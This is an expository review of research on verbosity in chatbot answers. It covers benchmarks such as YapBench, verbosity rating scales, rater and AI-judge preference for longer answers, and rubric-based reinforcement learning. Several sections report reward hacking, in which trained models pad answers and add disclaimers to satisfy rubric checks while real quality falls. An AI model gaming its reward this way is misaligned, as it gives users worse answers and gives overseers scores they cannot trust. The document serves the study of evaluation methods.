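In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured padding in responses to prompts that need only a few words, where it is easiest to recognize. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 English prompts. Sixty are too vague to answer, such as "help" or the number 42, and call for a brief acknowledgment or a request for clarification. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code.

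For each prompt, the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer by shortening a draft until any further cut would have made it wrong or unclear to a typical user. For "Who wrote 1984?" the minimal answer is "George Orwell." If reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimal answer, the researchers rewrote the prompt or dropped it.

The YapScore of a response is its number of extra characters:

YapScore = max(0, L − B)

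A response's YapScore is its length in characters minus the length of the minimal answer, not counting formatting symbols or hidden reasoning. "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25 characters and the minimal answer, "George Orwell", has 13, so the YapScore is 12. A model's YapIndex is the average of its median scores on the three types of prompt.

Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models. The table includes the best and worst overall, the best on facts, and the best on code:

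| Model | Vague prompts | Single facts | One line of code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 81 | 38.5 | 14.5 | 44.7 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 450 | 42.5 | 936 | 476.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

The low scores on factual questions mostly come from answering in full sentences. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is about 30 characters longer than "Canberra," so GPT-3.5 Turbo's median of 36 extra characters is hardly padding. GLM-4.5's median is nearly 1,000 extra characters, or about 160 words around a single fact. It added about 350 words to one line of code.

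A model can be brief with one kind of prompt and wordy with another. GPT-5 had the lowest padding score on factual prompts but often answered vague prompts with a paragraph. When the prompt was just "42", Gemini 3 Flash brought up molybdenum, rainbows, Jackie Robinson and Spider-Man.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ranked first overall, dates from 2023, and the researchers report a mild tendency for newer models to be wordier. The correlation with release date is only 0.21 across 57 models, which could easily be due to chance. The ranking may not match what people see in a chatbot today, because all the models date from 2025 or earlier and the researchers tested them without the standing instructions that companies add in their own apps.

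Padding can introduce errors as well as waste the reader's time. Asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury, then wrongly added that Pluto has a larger diameter, even though the same response gave the diameters as 4,879 km for Mercury and 2,377 km for Pluto. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that longer answers contain more claims, each of which could be wrong. The Grok example shows that this applies even to trivial questions.

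Other extra text seems worth keeping. When asked for the largest desert, Gemini 3 Pro named the Antarctic and explained that a desert is a place with little rain or snow. Borisov and colleagues give this response as an example of verbosity, but many people expect the answer to be the Sahara, and without the explanation they might think the model had made a mistake. The response also listed the three largest deserts, which is easier to call padding.

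Minimal answers also depend on judgment in small ways. The paper gives the minimal answer for the freezing point of water in Celsius as "0°C" in one place and "0" in another. A difference of two characters hardly matters for GLM-4.5, but is larger than Grok 4 Fast's median score on code.

### Verbosity from 0 to 4

YapBench needs someone to write a minimal answer for every prompt, which is impractical for open-ended questions. Instead, a person or an AI judge can rate each answer's verbosity. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, people rated verbosity and other qualities on five-point scales. The instructions for *HelpSteer* (2023) describe an answer with low verbosity as "direct to the point without extra wordings."

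Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, used human ratings from a later version, *HelpSteer2* (2024), to test an AI judge. The judge was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. It started with ambiguous instructions that mixed brevity with thoroughness and other virtues, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, revised them over five rounds. The two runs that they print in detail ended with different scales, both from 0 to 4:

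| Score | "Right amount" scale | "Wordiness" scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Far too brief to be useful | A single word or phrase |
| 1 | Somewhat too brief | A direct answer with little explanation |
| 2 | The right amount for the question | Moderate length, with some context |
| 3 | Some unnecessary detail or repetition | Noticeably long, with extra detail |
| 4 | Far too long, with filler | Very long, with a lot of redundancy |

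If someone asks for the largest planet, "Jupiter" should get a 2 on the right-amount scale and a 0 on the wordiness scale. On both scales a high score means too many words, but a low score is a fault only on the right-amount scale. The judge also received a message with each answer that described 0 as the worst score and 4 as the best, which fits neither scale.

On 75 new answers, the judge with the wordiness scale came somewhat closer to the human ratings, with a mean squared error of 0.61 against 0.81. That judge had also received extra training, so the scale may not be the reason. Nearly all the human ratings in the printed examples are 2, with a few 1s, so a judge that always answered 2 would have looked quite accurate.

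The judge often mistook length for padding. One question asked for a chemical symbol, and according to the judge, the answer added facts about silicon, such as its atomic number and uses. The judge repeatedly rated the answer 3, while the human rating was 2. YapBench would count all of those facts as excess. People may see a couple of related facts as normal in an AI answer, or they may have used 2 for any answer that did not stand out.

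Claude Opus 4.6 tried to correct the judge by telling it to give a padding score of 3 or 4 only if it found the same information in at least two places. This rule protects long answers that are full of useful material, but it also treats padding as only repetition. An answer with ten irrelevant facts, each mentioned once, could score no higher than 2.

### What a count of words misses

Researchers often measure verbosity by length because length is easy to count, even when they mean something else by verbosity. HelpSteer2 includes human ratings of verbosity but compares the wordiness of its trained models by average number of characters. Zhang and colleagues define verbosity by meaning but detect it by length. They chose questions with answers of at most three words, told 14 models to be as concise as possible, and called any longer response verbose.

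That is reasonable for their questions, and they found that verbose responses were less accurate, in one dataset by about 28 points on a measure of how much of the correct answer a response contained. The models also showed more signs of uncertainty when they were verbose. So extra words can be a warning sign, although a direct statement of uncertainty would be more informative.

For most questions, length alone is a poor measure of padding. "Great question! It depends on a lot of factors" is short, but a reader would lose nothing without it, while a recipe may need 300 words because it has twelve steps. YapBench avoids this problem by using only prompts with short answers, but it does not check whether a response is correct. If asked for the capital of Australia, a model that answered "Sydney" would get a perfect YapScore of 0, because "Sydney" is shorter than the correct answer, "Canberra."

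An invented example shows what a count leaves out. Someone writes, "My sister's wedding is on Saturday at 3 p.m. Should I take the direct flight that lands at 11 a.m., or the cheaper one that lands at 1 p.m. after a 40-minute connection?" The assistant gives a seven-sentence answer:

| Sentence | Words | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between a direct flight and a connection can be difficult. | 11 | Irrelevant | Restates the problem |
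| Take the direct flight. | 4 | Needed | Answers the question |
| With only 40 minutes to change planes, one delay could make you miss the wedding. | 15 | Needed | Gives the deciding reason |
| You will also board only once. | 6 | Weak | A real but minor advantage |
| Connecting flights became more common after the United States deregulated airlines in 1978. | 13 | Irrelevant | Has no bearing on the choice |
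| Flight times can change, so check with the airline before you leave. | 12 | Weak | Sensible, but true of every flight |
| Would you like help choosing a gift? | 7 | Irrelevant | Nobody asked about gifts |

The needed sentences make up 19 of the 68 words. If they are the minimal answer, the other 49 words are excess, and a length measure counts them all the same. But the sentence about boarding might make the case for the direct flight look weaker, while the offer to help with a gift probably takes the reader only a second or two. Cutting the reason about the 40-minute connection would shorten the answer more than cutting the sentence about deregulation, but that reason lets the reader judge whether the advice is sound.

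The marks would change with the traveler. For a parent with two toddlers, boarding only once could be nearly as important as arriving on time. The answer also omits what may be the best advice, to fly on Friday, and including it would improve the answer even though it adds length.

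## Why raters and AI judges often reward padded answers

In the experiments on bundles and lists of reasons, weak additions often lowered people's judgments. If AI answers work the same way, the sentence about boarding only once should make the traveler like the answer less. But longer AI answers mostly get higher ratings, although few studies have separated padding from useful length.

Chen and colleagues analyzed PRISM, a public dataset that other researchers collected in late 2023. It contains conversations between AI models and 1,396 online workers in 35 countries, each of whom held up to seven conversations. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues do not say whether the answers appeared side by side, but people could compare them, which makes this close to joint evaluation.

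The researchers measured twelve text features of 29,347 answers. They compared only answers to the same message, which removes differences between people and between questions. They also controlled for the model that wrote the answer, the answer's position in the display and the other eleven features. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, and the same increase in relevance to the message with 3.69 more. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.14 fewer.

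The effect of length is modest compared with the 52-point gap between the best and worst answers in a typical conversation. The study also doesn't show that people care more about length than about relevance. To measure relevance, software converted the message and the answer into lists of numbers and calculated how similar the lists were. An answer could score well by restating the question, and the scores had almost no connection with how helpful people said their chosen answer was.

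The result is only an association, so the longer answers may have been more useful. The median answer had only 57 words, fewer than the traveler's padded answer, partly because PRISM capped the length. Another sentence often adds something useful to an answer that short. Chen and colleagues found that 24 percent of participants asked in their comments at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, while 7 percent asked at least once for a shorter one.

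People also differed in how much length mattered. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person's ratings vary, length had an average weight of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If those weights follow a bell curve, about 9 percent of people would prefer the shorter answer, other things being equal. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. If that pattern holds when extrapolated, someone who asked for brevity every time would be roughly indifferent to length.

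### Citations that support nothing

A longer answer may contain more useful text as well as more padding. Citations give a more direct test, because each cited page can be checked against the claim beside it. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from AI assistants that search the web. Users asked their own questions, saw two answers side by side without the models' names, and voted for one. For about 800 conversations, a language model then sorted the cited pages by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or were irrelevant to it.

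The researchers extended the formula that links raters' choices to scores and used it to estimate how each feature was associated with winning votes. The last column applies that formula to two answers that are otherwise equally attractive.

| Feature (one unit more on a normalized scale) | Coefficient | Chance of winning the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Length, all questions | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, factual questions only | 0.156 | 54% |
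| Number of cited sources | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claims | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations that are irrelevant to their claims | 0.273 | 57% |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. This is the closest evidence that people reward irrelevant additions, but it is also correlational. A claim can be true and useful even if its citation is irrelevant, and an answer with many irrelevant citations may make more claims. The language model that checked the pages may also have made mistakes.

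Length mattered less than half as much for factual questions, perhaps because people can more easily tell that an answer is too long when they only wanted a date or a name.

Researchers' votes in *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed a different pattern. Scientists and scholars asked questions about research literature and voted between two answers. Both models received the same passages from papers and had to write in plain text, so formatting could not sway the vote. The platform has collected more than 20,000 votes. Supporting citations were associated with winning and irrelevant citations with losing, while the coefficient for length was only 0.141.

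The contrast suggests that irrelevant additions do better when raters can't recognize them. But the two platforms also differ in their questions, models and formatting, so their users' expertise may not be the whole reason.

### AI judges and reward models

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether AI judges prefer padded answers. They took answers that contained a numbered list, had a model reword the list, and put the reworded copy in front of the original list. Two of the three judges usually preferred the longer version, while GPT-4, the strongest judge at the time, seldom did. The longer version contained no new information, so the repetition itself must have caused the preference.

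*Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested models that listen to two spoken answers and choose between them. The models handled background noise well but still had a significant bias toward wordier answers.

Answer length can affect which model scores higher in a comparison. In *PiKa* (2025), Yin, Liang and colleagues trained the same base model on different collections of examples and had AI judges compare each resulting model's answers to 805 requests against reference answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, a model trained on a collection called Magpie-Pro won 28.5 percent of comparisons, and one trained on the researchers' own collection won 27.6 percent. The Magpie-Pro model's answers were longer, averaging 2,461 characters compared with 1,927 for the other model's. After a standard statistical adjustment for length, the Magpie-Pro model's win rate was 20.2 percent and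 the other model's was 29.0 percent.

The same adjustment lowered the Magpie-Pro model's result from 14.6 to 9.5 percent when GPT-5 was the judge. But the adjustment can't distinguish padding from useful length, so it would also lower the result of a model whose longer answers were better. The researchers had an interest in the outcome, because the adjustment favored their own data.

Yin and colleagues also offer counter-evidence, concluding that length was not the dominant factor in a reward model's choices. They gave the model five answers to each of 5,000 difficult prompts, and it chose the longest for only 30.8 percent of the prompts. The chosen answers averaged 7.5 percent longer than the rejected ones (5,343 characters against 4,969), and the correlation between length and score was 0.31.

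That conclusion seems right, but the reward model still favored length somewhat. If length had made no difference, it would have picked the longest of five answers about 20 percent of the time, and with 5,000 prompts the gap is far too large to be luck. All five answers also came from the same model at a setting that produces limited variation, so they may have differed too little in length to show the full preference. A correlation of 0.31 means that length could account for about 10 percent of the variation in scores. Some of that effect may be justified, because a request for an expert analysis often needs a long answer.

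None of these results involve people, whose choices can differ from an AI judge's. In a test based on SciArena's votes, the best AI judge agreed with the researchers' choices only 65.1 percent of the time.

### Why a weak addition might help

The earlier experiments suggest several reasons why an addition that lowers ratings of a bundle might raise ratings of an AI answer, but most of these reasons have not been tested on AI answers.

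*Raters compare answers.* Middle-tier publications raised the law professors' evaluations when they saw two candidates side by side. A rater who sees two answers may also notice the extra paragraph and give credit for it. For human raters this is an inference, because everyone in the three studies could compare answers. To test it, researchers could show some people the traveler's seven-sentence answer, others a two-sentence version, and a third group both. If comparison matters, the long version should do worst among people who see it alone.

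Jeong and colleagues reported in 2025 that comparing answers in pairs amplifies AI judges' biased preferences. But Manakul and colleagues found that their audio judges were more reliable when they compared two answers than when they scored one at a time. Both can be true if comparison makes a judge more consistent and also gives superficial differences more influence.

Guidelines may lead raters to consider each item on a checklist separately, as people who put together a bundle seem to. But PRISM participants gave each answer a single overall rating, and Search Arena users cast a single vote. Length was associated with better results in both, so people don't need a checklist to favor longer answers. Those studies can't show whether a checklist would strengthen that preference, a question that comes up more directly in reinforcement learning with rubrics.

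*Checking relevance takes time.* Search Arena answers to recommendation requests cited 6.9 sources on average. If each source takes a minute to open and skim, checking both answers would take about 14 minutes, and few volunteers will do that before voting. The difference between Search Arena and SciArena fits this explanation, since researchers know their field and may recognize an irrelevant paper from its title. But neither study measured how often people opened the sources or varied how hard the sources were to check.

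Something similar could happen with sentences. The traveler can see that airline deregulation is irrelevant, but someone asking about a medicine may not know whether a sentence on how the liver processes it matters. Padding might therefore earn more credit on subjects the user knows little about, though none of these studies tested that.

*Raters assume that the extra text matters.* After each conversation in PRISM, participants rated their favorite answer on several qualities. When the favorite was longer than its competitors, they tended to rate it as more factual and informative. Its information density, measured as the number of figures and names per 100 words, made almost no difference to these ratings. Padding lengthens an answer but lowers its density, so an inattentive reader might mistake a padded answer for an informative one. However, the associations are small, and the longer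 answers may have contained more facts. Density is also a crude measure, because a clear explanation may need no figures or names.

The conversational account of the dilution effect also relies on the assumption that included information is relevant, but it predicts the opposite result. People who assume that tennis has something to do with Robert's grades become less sure of a prediction based on his study time, while raters who assume that a paragraph has something to do with the question give the answer credit for including it. The assumption can have either effect because people are judging Robert in the first case and the answer in the second.

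The readers of reasons to quit smoking reported how inclined they were to quit, while PRISM participants and Search Arena users judged the answer itself. A traveler could find the seven-sentence answer more helpful and still be less convinced that the direct flight is better. Researchers could test this by asking people both to rate the answer and to say which flight they would book. If people rated the padded answer higher but followed its advice less often, a reward model trained only on the ratings would learn to score less persuasive answers higher.

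### Whether language models show dilution themselves

A judge that rewards a padded answer treats the padding as part of what it has to score. Irrelevant text can also be part of the evidence for a decision, as in the dilution experiments. In *When to Stop Asking*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) tested how irrelevant text affects models that have to decide whether they know enough about a patient.

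The researchers used 15 medical scoring systems with fixed cut-offs. One, CHADS2, estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke. A score of 2 or more counts as high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure has at least 2 points, so the case is settled because the missing facts cannot change the result. A patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and stroke history are unknown, could have anywhere from 1 to 4 points, so the case is open.

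Each model saw a settled case and an open case and had to pick the settled one. The researchers then gave one case an extra sentence that did not affect the score, about something like a drug allergy or family history. The table shows the share of wrong choices when the models answered without extended reasoning. Each figure is based on 120 pairs.

| Model | No added text | Irrelevant sentence in the settled case | Irrelevant sentence in the open case |
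|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 47.5% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.5% | 55.8% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.2% | 54.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.5% | 61.7% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.5% | 50.0% | 30.8% |

All five models became less likely to pick whichever case had the irrelevant sentence. That raised the error rate when the sentence was in the settled case and lowered it when the sentence was in the open one. The sentences averaged eight tokens (about six words), and longer additions had a larger effect. A doctor using such a model might order an unnecessary test because the file mentioned an irrelevant allergy.

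This resembles dilution, because a useless detail weakened a conclusion that the evidence justified. Averaging explains it only if the models leaned toward calling both cases settled, since a neutral detail would then lower both judgments. If a model leaned toward calling the open case unsettled, a neutral detail should have raised that judgment toward the middle. Meyvis and Janiszewski's one-sided search fits more easily. A model that checks only whether each sentence helps to settle the case could treat an irrelevant allergy as a sign that the case isn't settled, just as a shopper counts an irrelevant fact against a toothpaste. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show what the models would conclude about one patient, because every question was a choice between two cases.

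Adding a relevant fact had the opposite effect, even when the fact did not settle the question. Claude Opus 4.5 with its highest reasoning setting was wrong 12.5 percent of the time on the original pairs, but 23.3 percent of the time when the open case contained one more relevant fact. Extended reasoning greatly reduced the effect of irrelevant text in most cases, and GPT-5.5 at its highest setting was almost always right. Extended reasoning reduced the effect of relevant facts less, and that effect persisted in most of the models.

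If AI judges treat answers the way these models treated patients, a weak but relevant reason, such as boarding only once, might raise an answer's score, while an obvious digression might lower it. That would help explain why longer answers can do well even with judges that notice irrelevant material. But judging whether a file is complete is very different from judging whether an answer is good.

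Irrelevant text can also make a model miss important content. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that two models, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral, gradually became worse at identifying harmful sentences as the number of sentences in the input grew. The extra text seems to make the important sentences harder to find, which is a different problem from giving weight to useless ones.

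Safety judges, which decide whether a message to an AI assistant is safe, seem less affected by irrelevant text. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of them on messages that contained recent slang or references to recent events. Adding an explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.06, while adding an explanation that belonged to a different message caused no notable drop.

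This is weaker evidence against dilution than it seems. The judges answered only "safe" or "unsafe", so a judge that became less confident without changing its verdict would appear unaffected. A stable average can also hide verdicts that changed in opposite directions. On a second set of messages in four languages, the judges kept the same verdict more than 70 percent of the time whether the added context was relevant or not, so some verdicts did change.

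The judges may also have ignored irrelevant context because they ignore much of what they read. Alloula and colleagues gave them altered definitions of safety, including one that made any mention of sexual content unsafe and any mention of self-harm safe. Following the altered definitions would have changed more than 15 percent of the verdicts on the messages in four languages, but the judges changed only about 5 percent. When the researchers labeled the same categories 1 and 2 and described them without mentioning safety, the judges responded more than twice as much to the changes. They seem to have understood the new definitions but kept to the idea of safety they had learned in training.

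A judge that has learned to associate long answers with good ones might be just as hard to redirect, so telling it to ignore length might have less effect than a developer expects. However, Alloula and colleagues tested only instructions about safety.

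## Checklist scoring in reinforcement learning

Developers use rubrics partly because reward models and AI judges tend to favor long answers. A rubric should reduce this bias because the judge only has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. But when developers train a model on rubric scores, its answers often get much longer and, in some experiments, worse.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by researchers at Scale AI, studies reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving the thing the score should measure. The researchers trained copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, and an AI judge scored them against the rubric.

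In each subject, one copy of the model trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. To check whether the gains were real, the researchers used a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that took no part in the training. On medical criteria, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority 83 percent of the time and the strong judge 92 percent.

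### The reward formula

The reward for an answer is

R = (Σ₊ wk·gk + Σ₋ |wk|·(1 − gk)) / Σ |wk|

Here k is a criterion in the rubric, wk is its weight, and gk is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if not. Σ₊ sums over criteria with positive weights, which describe good features, and Σ₋ sums over those with negative weights, which describe faults. An answer earns the absolute value of a criterion's weight by having the good feature or avoiding the fault. The denominator is the sum of these absolute values over all criteria, so R is always between 0 and 1.

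In the Scale AI data every weight was positive, so the formula reduces to

R = Σ wk·gk / Σ wk

Like the equal-weight score in *RubricArmor*, this is a mean that behaves like the adding rule. In Anderson's formula, each new item increases the total weight, but here the total weight is fixed however much the model writes. If g′k is the verdict after the model adds a sentence, the reward changes by

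R′ − R = Σ wk·(g′k − gk) / Σ wk

Adding a sentence that meets another criterion raises the reward by that criterion's share of the total weight. Adding a sentence lowers the reward only if it makes the answer fail a criterion it had met, which usually requires a criterion about that particular fault. For example, a false medical claim would lower the reward if the rubric required the answer to contain no medical errors. A true but useless sentence would not lower it unless the rubric had a criterion about irrelevance or wordiness.

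Suppose a rubric has five criteria with equal weights, and a single statement is enough to meet one of them:

| Answer | Statements | Criteria met | Rubric score | Statements that earn credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 100% |
| Long | 12 | 3 | 0.6 | 25% |
| Long, with one more criterion met | 12 | 4 | 0.8 | 33% |

The rubric gives the first two answers the same score, although nine of the twelve statements in the second earn no credit. It gives the third answer the highest score, but the short answer has by far the highest share of statements that earn credit. Neither number measures usefulness by itself. If the fourth criterion is to call an ambulance, the third answer is the best despite its padding. An answer with one statement that meets one criterion would have a perfect share but a rubric score of only 0.2.

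The model isn't given the rubric during training, so it can't limit its answer to statements that will earn credit. Suppose each extra statement has an independent one-in-ten chance of meeting another criterion. Nine extra statements then have a 61 percent chance of meeting at least one, and the score doesn't fall if none do. Among 16 answers to the same prompt, the ones with more statements will therefore tend to score above average, and training will favor them.

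### What happened to the answers

With the weak judge, the training scores rose sharply while the panel's scores soon leveled off. For the medical model, the panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of the weak judge's new credit at the first check and 65 percent by the end of training. Across all the models, about a fifth of the wrong credits went to text that was on the right topic but did not make the required claim, and about a third went to answers that met only part of a criterion. Both errors favor answers that touch briefly on many topics.

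Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar gap between judges with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. On hard medical questions, the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31 percent and then fell. They attribute the gap to generic criteria that appear in many rubrics. A model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary could satisfy "well-organized" every time, whatever the summary contains.

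The strong judge made far fewer mistakes in the Scale AI experiments, with the panel rejecting 15 to 21 percent of its new medical credits. But the answers still got worse in some ways. The panel compared answers from the original model and the medical model trained with the strong judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent without it.

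Over the training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, or from roughly 350 words to more than 900. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what the extra text did:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
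| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Conciseness fell by 2.9 points, relevance by 1.1 and factual correctness by 0.85. Only completeness improved, so the longer answers contained some useful material.

The panel's preference for the original model depends partly on the judges' instructions, which were to rate conciseness and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several mistakes. The judges were AI models, so the experiment does not show which answers patients would prefer.

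### Presence-based and absence-based criteria

The researchers had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics by what the judge had to check. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. Absence-based criteria require an answer to avoid something, such as an error or an invented detail. Presence-based criteria accounted for 90.2 percent of the weight and absence-based criteria for 8.6 percent.

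During training, the answers went from meeting 27.6 to 42.5 percent of the presence-based criteria, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which rose from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. After weighting, the presence-based criteria added about 13.4 points to the average score and the absence-based criteria subtracted about 0.2. Even if the trained model had failed every absence-based criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points.

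The researchers also compared answers to the same prompt at eight stages of training. Longer answers met more presence-based criteria (correlation 0.53), but length was unrelated to how many absence-based criteria they met. Answers that met more presence-based criteria also contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones, but the proportion of incorrect claims was about the same. That could explain some of the drop in the correctness rating, because the judges' scale counted errors regardless of the number of correct claims. An answer with one or two mistakes got a 5, and one with three or four got a 3.

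The researchers caution that these links are correlational. They trained each version of the model once and did not change the mix of criteria to see whether the answers became shorter. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) less cautiously describes the model as exploiting presence-based criteria by writing longer answers, and calls this the mechanism.

The same model's answers also grew longer on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. But the increase was smaller, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench's rubrics give absence-based criteria 22.5 percent of the weight, but that can't explain the smaller increase, because the model had not trained on those rubrics.

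Some criteria with negative weights penalize omissions. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reprints part of a HealthBench rubric for someone whose neck hurts from looking at a phone. One criterion takes away 5 points if the answer does not recommend professional help for worsening headaches, tingling or weakness, or for new numbness. An answer can avoid that penalty only by adding the recommendation. The rubric-writing instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) likewise allow "pitfall" criteria, with weights of −1 or −2, that begin with "Does not mention".

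### The length or the sum

Under those instructions, essential criteria have a weight of 5, and an answer that misses one is invalid. Optional criteria, such as extra depth, have a weight of 1 or 2. But in a weighted sum, meeting three optional criteria worth 2 points each more than makes up for missing an essential one.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that this kind of compensation, not length itself, makes the answers worse. After the small model Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria, in which physicians had agreed on what an appropriate answer needs, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should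 not bury its advice to seek care in a lot of text.

To see what the reward encouraged, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary, risky test raised it by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. Neither change was larger than that from a simple paraphrase. Adding correct and relevant material that no criterion asked for raised the reward by 22.7 points. Under the formula, such material should earn nothing, so it must have met some criteria incidentally or made the judge too generous.

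The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time:

| How the model trained | Physicians' criteria | Detailed rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

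Halving the response limit shortened the answers by 42 percent but hardly changed their score on the physicians' criteria. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give one score recovered nearly 40 percent of the loss. The criteria were the same, so the way the judge combined them mattered.

This is good evidence against the weighted sum, but it doesn't completely rule out length as a cause. The trained model's answers had been about four times as long as the untrained model's, so after a cut of 42 percent they were still more than twice as long. None of the changes returned the score to its starting level. In a comparison across subjects, a similar score for appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers can't explain the exception, though they suggest that a model trained on writing may work new material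 into the text instead of adding it on.

These results resemble Weaver and colleagues' scholarship experiment, in which adding $15 for books put off evaluators who formed one impression of the offer but not those who memorized its parts. A judge who checks criteria one at a time is in a similar position to the second group, and an extra paragraph can only help. The comparison is only an analogy, because the Scale AI panel rated five qualities separately even without the rubric, so its judgment was not purely holistic. The training experiment also measured changes in a model's answers, not in a judge's opinion of the same answer after padding. A closer test would have a judge score one answer with and without weak additions, first criterion by criterion and then as a whole.

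### Other evidence on rubrics and length

In most of these studies, length changed as a result of training. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed it directly in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* by asking two models for concise, default or detailed answers to the same 406 clinical cases. Median answer length grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters for one model and from about 820 to 2,500 for the other. Both models' rubric scores rose with length. Asking for more detail can therefore raise a score without any training, but the detailed answers may also have been better.

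The link between length and rubric scores is weaker for long research reports. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found correlations of about 0.20 to 0.28 for reports by Gemini and ChatGPT, so length could account for 4 to 8 percent of the variation in scores. *ResearchRubrics* suggests that the link partly reflects how much information the reports contain.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to distrust such correlations. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher with all six AI judges, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But sets of answers that averaged about 520 characters scored no better than sets that averaged about 230 (0.868 against 0.875). The researchers conclude that the judges gave credit for meeting criteria, not for length. The formula predicts this, since text that meets no criterion earns nothing. It also means that a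 wordy model scores the same as a concise one that covers the same points.

*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that without a length penalty in the rubric-based reward, answers kept growing during training until their length became unstable. With the penalty, their length stayed steady. When the reward was based only on the outcome, with no rubrics, answers shrank to almost nothing.

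Training with checklists does not always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained models with 29 general criteria distilled from HealthBench's rubrics, using only those relevant to each prompt. The trained model's answers averaged about 364 tokens, compared with 683 for the original model. Training on HealthBench's own detailed rubrics also shortened answers, to about 425 tokens.

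This conflicts with the idea that rubrics always reward extra text. One possible reason the answers got shorter is that many of the general criteria concern how an answer treats the evidence, such as not inventing laboratory results, and a model can't satisfy those by listing more facts. The reward also subtracted a point for each fault. But neither reason fully explains why the detailed rubrics shortened the answers too. The prompts may also matter. They were tasks with health data, such as writing clinical notes, and a good answer to these may be shorter than the original model's. The researchers warn that a model can write shorter answers and still take shortcuts, such as using stock phrases or too many disclaimers.

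Rubric content also made a difference in *Auto-Rubric* (2025), which used rubrics to choose the better of two answers and trained a model on those choices. Its rubrics explicitly included clarity and conciseness. On one benchmark, the resulting model won 42.8 percent of comparisons before an adjustment for length and 42.2 percent after it. On another, a model trained on a standard reward model's choices lost 4.8 points after an adjustment for style.

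## When and how to penalize padded answers

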